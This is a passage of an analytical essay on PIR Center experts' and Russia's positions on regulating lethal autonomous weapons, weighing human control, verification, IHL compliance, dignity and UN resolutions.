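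Someone with these fears can accept indirect control of a single weapon. If people are too slow to supervise each attack, it makes sense for them to decide earlier, when they have time, and to fix the targets, area and duration before launch.

An operator who has two seconds to cancel an attack with the emergency stop is in much the same position as one who has two seconds to approve it. The earlier decisions only help if people really make them. If an AI system drafts the plan, proposes the targets and recommends the limits, the commander's indirect control may also amount to no more than pressing the button. Kozyulin told the same 2026 seminar that humans had reached the point of carrying out commands issued by AI. He also argued that humans must answer for what AI does because they retain indirect control. If humans are already carrying out AI's commands, that argument needs more support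 than he gave it.

Kozyulin's slides describe Lavender, an Israeli system that, by his account, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The Israeli army disputes such descriptions. Lavender is outside both the Russian and the ICRC definitions because it attacks nobody itself, but a soldier who approves its suggestions without checking them has the single button that Kozyulin warned about. He concludes that people must keep control of AI in command systems too, but does not specify how much time or information they would need.

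### The case for a common standard

The ICRC argues that users of autonomous weapons probably cannot tell who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, and that unpredictable AI makes this worse. It therefore wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Russia's list includes most of these limits too. The dispute is about who sets them and whether they bind everyone. The ICRC argues that shared rules would also spare developers legal risk and expensive redesigns.

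Austria made the same case to the CCW's parties in September 2026, warning against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia told the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that states should decide the forms of control for themselves. Austria has the better argument if the purpose is to protect people from other countries' weapons, because a national standard gives neighbouring countries little assurance if the government need not disclose it and can change it at any time.

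The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The campaigners first ask whether the human could have affected the result, whereas Kozyulin is sure that a human is responsible and infers from this that the system is acceptable.

An operator's control doesn't guarantee that a weapon will be used lawfully, however. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako points to Russian drones in Ukraine that operators steer through a fibre-optic cable. Because the cable resists jamming, the operator can watch the attack and abort it until the end, which is the kind of intervention Russia recommends. Russian forces have nevertheless used such drones to hunt civilians. Mako takes this as evidence against Russia's faith in safeguards and national discretion. But we can learn little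 from it about weapons that choose their own targets, because people chose the targets here.

Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the PIR Center's Advisory Board and head of marketing at Evocargo, which makes driverless trucks, raised a technical objection when commenting on Kozyulin's talk at the April seminar. According to the PIR Center, she said that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that human values are extremely difficult to put into a form a machine can use.

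Her first point weakens one of the limits that Malov and the Russian government count as control, the limit on types of target. An order to attack only military vehicles does not protect a school bus that the software mistakes for a troop carrier. Limits on area and duration are more reliable because they confine the damage even when the software misidentifies a target.

Tseshkovskaya also said that coordination becomes harder as AI grows more autonomous, because more intelligent systems find more sophisticated ways around restrictions. The center's account gives no example, and she may have been thinking of AI agents in general, not weapons. But if she is right, states that rely on restrictions set in advance will have to retest them with each more capable system.

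## Do PIR Center experts want a ban, new rules or neither?

Neither Malov nor Kozyulin wants a ban on LAWS. Malov thinks existing law is sufficient and that the CCW should produce at most non-binding guidance. Kozyulin thinks a ban is impossible, but in April 2026 he left open whether states need other binding rules.

### Russia's legal case

In May 2024, Russia argued against new rules in a submission to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of views from governments and other organisations. Russia says that IHL applies in full to LAWS, including the usual rules on attacks. Few dispute this. It adds that the person planning the operation decides whether and how to use the weapons. Russia concludes that it has "no convincing grounds" to accept new restrictions or adapt IHL, and that even talks on "rules of conduct" are premature.

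Russia also argues that LAWS can hit military targets more accurately than a human operator and avoid mistakes caused by the operator's mental or physical state or "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Beliefs are an odd item on this list, since they sometimes stop a soldier from carrying out an unlawful order.

In a 2023 statement that Kozyulin quotes in his slides, Russia's Foreign Ministry also rejected a moratorium on developing and using LAWS. Russia prefers to discuss them at the CCW because the GGE weighs humanitarian concerns against defence interests and decides by consensus. In its 2025 submission on military AI, Russia applied nearly all of these arguments to all weapons that use AI.

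The argument is weak where it moves from "the law applies" to "the law is enough". The CCW's protocols exist to turn general principles into rules about particular weapons. IHL already prohibited unnecessary suffering when states specifically banned blinding lasers in 1995. The ICRC told the United Nations that IHL constrains autonomous weapons, but that states disagree about the limits it sets and so need new rules for legal certainty.

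Human Rights Watch went further in the same collection, arguing that letting machines select and attack targets without further human intervention is incompatible with the rules of distinction and proportionality. If so, these weapons are already unlawful, and Russia could reasonably question the need for a treaty. A treaty would still add agreement on how the rules apply to these weapons, because Russia reads the same rules and reaches the opposite conclusion.

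### Malov's proposals

In his chapter for the PIR Center, Malov finds it "hard not to agree" with the states that see no need to modernise the law. He also repeats the government's argument that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience are not sufficient grounds for a ban. Few of his opponents rely on these principles alone. Human Rights Watch, for example, invokes the Martens Clause, which contains them, together with distinction, proportionality, accountability and the right to life.

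He also reports Russia's view that the Martens Clause applies only to human behaviour, including how people program and use a weapon, because nobody can demand humanity from a machine. That is true, but deciding to deploy a machine that picks its own targets is also human behaviour.

Malov would accept new treaty restrictions only if there were clear evidence that a weapon can never comply with IHL, for example because it is indiscriminate. A total ban on LAWS would fail this test, since a weapon that attacks only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea could comply. But the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons might pass. Users of these weapons can't foresee what will trigger an attack or can't limit its effects, so a commander can't reliably direct them at a military target.

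Malov acknowledges that Article 36 weapon reviews are national procedures without international oversight or common standards, and that the vast majority of states have no procedure at all. Yet he finds it "hardly possible not to agree" that a universal mandatory mechanism for LAWS would be redundant. It would be redundant only if something else did the same job. He mentions a voluntary exchange of best practices, but with exceptions for national security and trade secrets, which could easily cover the test results other states would most want to see.

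He would rather persuade more states to join Additional Protocol I and existing parties to withdraw their reservations. This is his most useful legal proposal, because the treaty would then require the United States, among others, to review new weapons. But the new parties' reviews would be unsupervised, like those of existing parties.

Malov also wants the talks to stay in the CCW. He fears a repeat of the treaty on cluster munitions, which its supporters negotiated outside the convention in 2008. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which favours a binding prohibition, similarly warned the UN in 2024 that a parallel process started while the GGE was still working was unlikely to produce a treaty that all the major states would ratify. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, argues that the CCW "has run its course" and that committed states can write a strong treaty in 15 months or less. Both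 could be right, since states can write a treaty faster without those that object to it.

Malov suggests "a set of best practices or recommendations with regard to potential LAWS" as the outcome. He complains that the discussions "largely lack a goal to work towards", although this partly results from the discussion-only mandate that Russia defended. The GGE's report of September 2026 gave him something close to what he wanted. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) had already argued that political declarations and codes of conduct have value but are insufficient alone, and that some would work better once a treaty was in place.

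### How Kozyulin's position changed

In his 2018 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Kozyulin took a legal position close to Malov's. He argued that existing norms contain "an exhaustive list of rules and restrictions in warfare", so it was a mistake to think that LAWS had exposed gaps that states must fill immediately. He reported that other experts wanted more detailed rules because they feared governments would interpret these norms in their own favour, but he did not respond to their concern. He ended by warning that military AI could open Pandora's box and saying that this should be prevented in advance.

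These views are more compatible than they look, because Kozyulin worried about arms races and about leaders having too little time to decide, and IHL, which governs how people fight, does little about either. The law could be complete in its own field and still not prevent what he feared. That would require another remedy, such as arms control, but he did not propose one.

According to the PIR Center (2022), he argued at a seminar on 24 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, that prohibiting or restricting the development of LAWS did not seem feasible. He also said that LAWS could comply with IHL no worse than humans, and perhaps better. He argued that the real reason to consider limiting them was human dignity, the subject of his talk to the ICRC's round table three months earlier.

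The first and last of these conflict somewhat, because a reason for limits is of little use if states cannot impose any. He may have meant that states cannot stop the development of LAWS but can limit their use. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, who attended the seminar, came to a similar conclusion in her comments, saying that the technology could no longer be stopped and that it was wiser to discuss regulating its use than banning it.

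By April 2026 Kozyulin had become more open-minded about the need for new law. He still held that states cannot ban LAWS or halt their development, but he now said one of their tasks was to determine whether existing law is sufficient, whether they need binding norms and, if so, which ones. The PIR Center (2026) also reports that he saw "a certain stagnation" in the international discussion.

He seems to have moved the other way on dignity. He concludes in his slides that ethical norms, human rights and human dignity "are taken into account, but not discussed". He may be recommending this or describing how diplomats behave, and the Russian phrase can also mean that these values are beyond dispute. Whichever he meant, he no longer presented dignity as the main reason for limits. But the 2022 and 2026 evidence consists of press summaries and slides, so some of the change may come from what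 they leave out.

### Trust, verification and jamming

Kozyulin's slides list four obstacles to a ban: a lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio links and electronic warfare. He does not explain them there, but one can reconstruct the argument.

If two hostile neighbours agreed not to use drones that select their own targets, each would suspect the other of cheating. An inspector could count the drones, but a permitted drone might differ from a prohibited one only in its software. Kozyulin noted in 2016 that the Russian army could reprogram its remote-controlled robots for more autonomy.

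If one side starts jamming, a drone that needs its operator loses contact and may fail, while a drone that chooses its own targets keeps operating. Underwater drones can lose contact even without jamming, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. Kozyulin's slides include the Orca, an American robot submarine that relies on an acoustic link when submerged. The treaty is therefore hard to verify, and obeying it can put a country at a military disadvantage.

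Kozyulin is right about verification, but that point alone does not support his conclusion. States have banned other weapons without providing for inspections, including blinding lasers and biological weapons. The biological weapons ban also shows the risk, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. Still, even when cheating is possible, a ban can give governments a reason to refuse a weapon and a basis for condemning those who use it.

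The same objection applies to the alternatives Malov and the Russian government offer, because outsiders can't verify national forms of control or unpublished Article 36 reviews either. If a lack of verification makes a treaty worthless, voluntary recommendations are worth even less. Moldova supports limits and told the UN that they would require national and international mechanisms for monitoring and accountability.

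The argument from jamming is stronger, because it explains why autonomous weapons are more tempting than blinding lasers were. But designers don't have to let a machine choose whom to kill just because jamming can cut the radio link. A drone can navigate by itself to a target that a person has selected, return home, or stay connected to its operator through a fibre-optic cable, as Russian drones have in Ukraine.

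Neither Human Rights Watch nor the ICRC dealt directly with verification or jamming in its 2024 submission, but the ICRC proposed a rule that would cover a lost link. If a user cannot supervise an autonomous weapon and switch it off, the weapon would have to have an effective mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC also does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, so an army facing heavy jamming could still use a predictable one against radars.

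Kozyulin's argument therefore counts mainly against a total ban. It is a weaker objection to a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, which need not stop all development. Human Rights Watch noted that China clarified in 2018 that it wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch also want to prohibit the development of anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but compliance with that would be harder to check.

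### Can LAWS obey the law better than people?

Kozyulin said in 2022 that practice had shown modern lethal autonomous weapons make it possible to comply more reliably with international humanitarian law. He also said that all recorded violations of that law in recent decades had involved 20th-century weapons.

In the 2026 slides, his example is the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He lists weapons that, according to Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others, the parties used against civilian objects:

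- 122-mm and 152-mm artillery
- Grad rockets, and Smerch rockets with cluster warheads
- cluster munitions for the Israeli-made LAR-160 launcher
- aerial bombs and Scud-B ballistic missiles

On the next slide he lists the drones in the same war, including the Bayraktar TB2, the Heron TP and the Harop, and calls them prototypes of LAWS. None of them is on the list of weapons used against civilian objects, so he evidently wants the reader to conclude that the newer weapons were cleaner.

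This doesn't follow, because the number of violations depends on how often soldiers use each weapon. If one in a hundred attacks with either weapon is unlawful, an army that fires 10,000 rockets and carries out 100 drone strikes would commit about 100 violations with rockets and one with drones. Kozyulin doesn't say what share of each weapon's attacks were unlawful.

Even a perfect record for the drones would reveal little about autonomy, because operators on the ground fly the Bayraktar and the Heron and choose their targets. He doesn't say how often anyone let the Harop find targets with its own sensors. At most, his example supports precise weapons under human control. And if LAWS proper do not exist yet, as Malov writes in his chapter, they have no record of use to judge them by.

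The age of a weapon also doesn't explain why someone fired it at a town. A commander who chose the town deliberately could send an autonomous weapon there too. Kozyulin's claim also fits badly with a case in his own slides, where new technology did not produce better compliance. By his account, which Israel disputes, Lavender and a related targeting program allowed for 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one Hamas militant, and the actual ratio in Gaza was over 100 to one.

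Kozyulin also tries to show how a machine could follow each rule. For distinction, he suggests image libraries and pattern recognition. For proportionality, he says the machine would need the "ability to assess military advantages" and would have to balance them against the means used. For precautions, it would need information about the civilian population's needs.

The first suggestion is a real method, at least for objects such as tanks. The second restates the problem, since his critics doubt that a machine can judge military advantage. The ICRC objects that even distinction is difficult when the target is a person, because a machine using a general target profile is unlikely to recognise that someone is surrendering, wounded or sick.

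Malov reports another argument for LAWS, that machines do not act out of vengeance, panic or prejudice. But they also lack compassion, which Kozyulin acknowledged in 2018 often restrains people. Removing emotion could therefore help or harm civilians, depending on which effect is stronger in a given war.

The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against assuming that precise weapons will automatically protect people. But the ICRC's evidence has the same weakness as Kozyulin's example. Armies in those wars used old and new weapons together, so nobody can tell from the overall destruction what autonomous targeting contributed.

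### Human dignity

If LAWS became better than soldiers at obeying IHL, most objections about distinction and proportionality would lose their force, but the objection from dignity would remain. This is probably why, in 2022, Kozyulin called dignity the real reason for limits. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to lose one, and that it reduces its targets to data points. The ICRC adds that killing people by a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force.

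An artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either, but someone chose where and when to fire it. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will kill, so the objection is strongest when a machine selects individual people and weakest when it attacks a radar or an incoming missile.

Kozyulin's argument from dignity therefore leads naturally to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which both organisations want. This is narrower than the total ban he considers impossible, and he could have supported it while still believing that LAWS may comply with IHL. The published accounts of his talks give no sign that he did.

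### Two UN resolutions on one slide

Kozyulin's slides also give a wrong impression of what the UN has asked states to do. One slide describes UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), but several details belong to resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted three weeks earlier.

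| | Kozyulin's slide on 79/239 | Resolution 79/239 | Resolution 79/62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2 December 2024 | 24 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 |
| Subject | Military AI | Military AI | LAWS |
| Talks | Intergovernmental consultations on rules | Encourages voluntary exchanges | Two days of informal consultations in 2025 |
| Deadline for a treaty | End of 2026 | None | None |
| Votes against | Russia and the United States named | 2 | 3 |

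The 2026 deadline probably comes from the UN secretary-general, who called for a treaty by then. Resolution 79/62 only notes his calls for urgent negotiations and asks the GGE to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025. Human Rights Watch (2024) explained that the resolution did not mandate treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them.

However, the United States did not vote against either resolution. It supported 79/62, and only North Korea and Russia opposed the draft of 79/239 in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Kozyulin may have been thinking of the American vote against the December 2025 LAWS resolution.

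Russia's objections on the slide do fit resolution 79/239, because they concern the "responsible" use of military AI. But because of the slide's mistake, a reader would wrongly think that the Assembly had already demanded a finished treaty and that the United States had voted with Russia in 2024.

### After the November conference

The PIR Center does not appear to have commented publicly on the review conference by early December 2026. The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued while the conference was still meeting, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Kozyulin had left open in April whether new rules should be binding, and the conference passed that question to the GGE.
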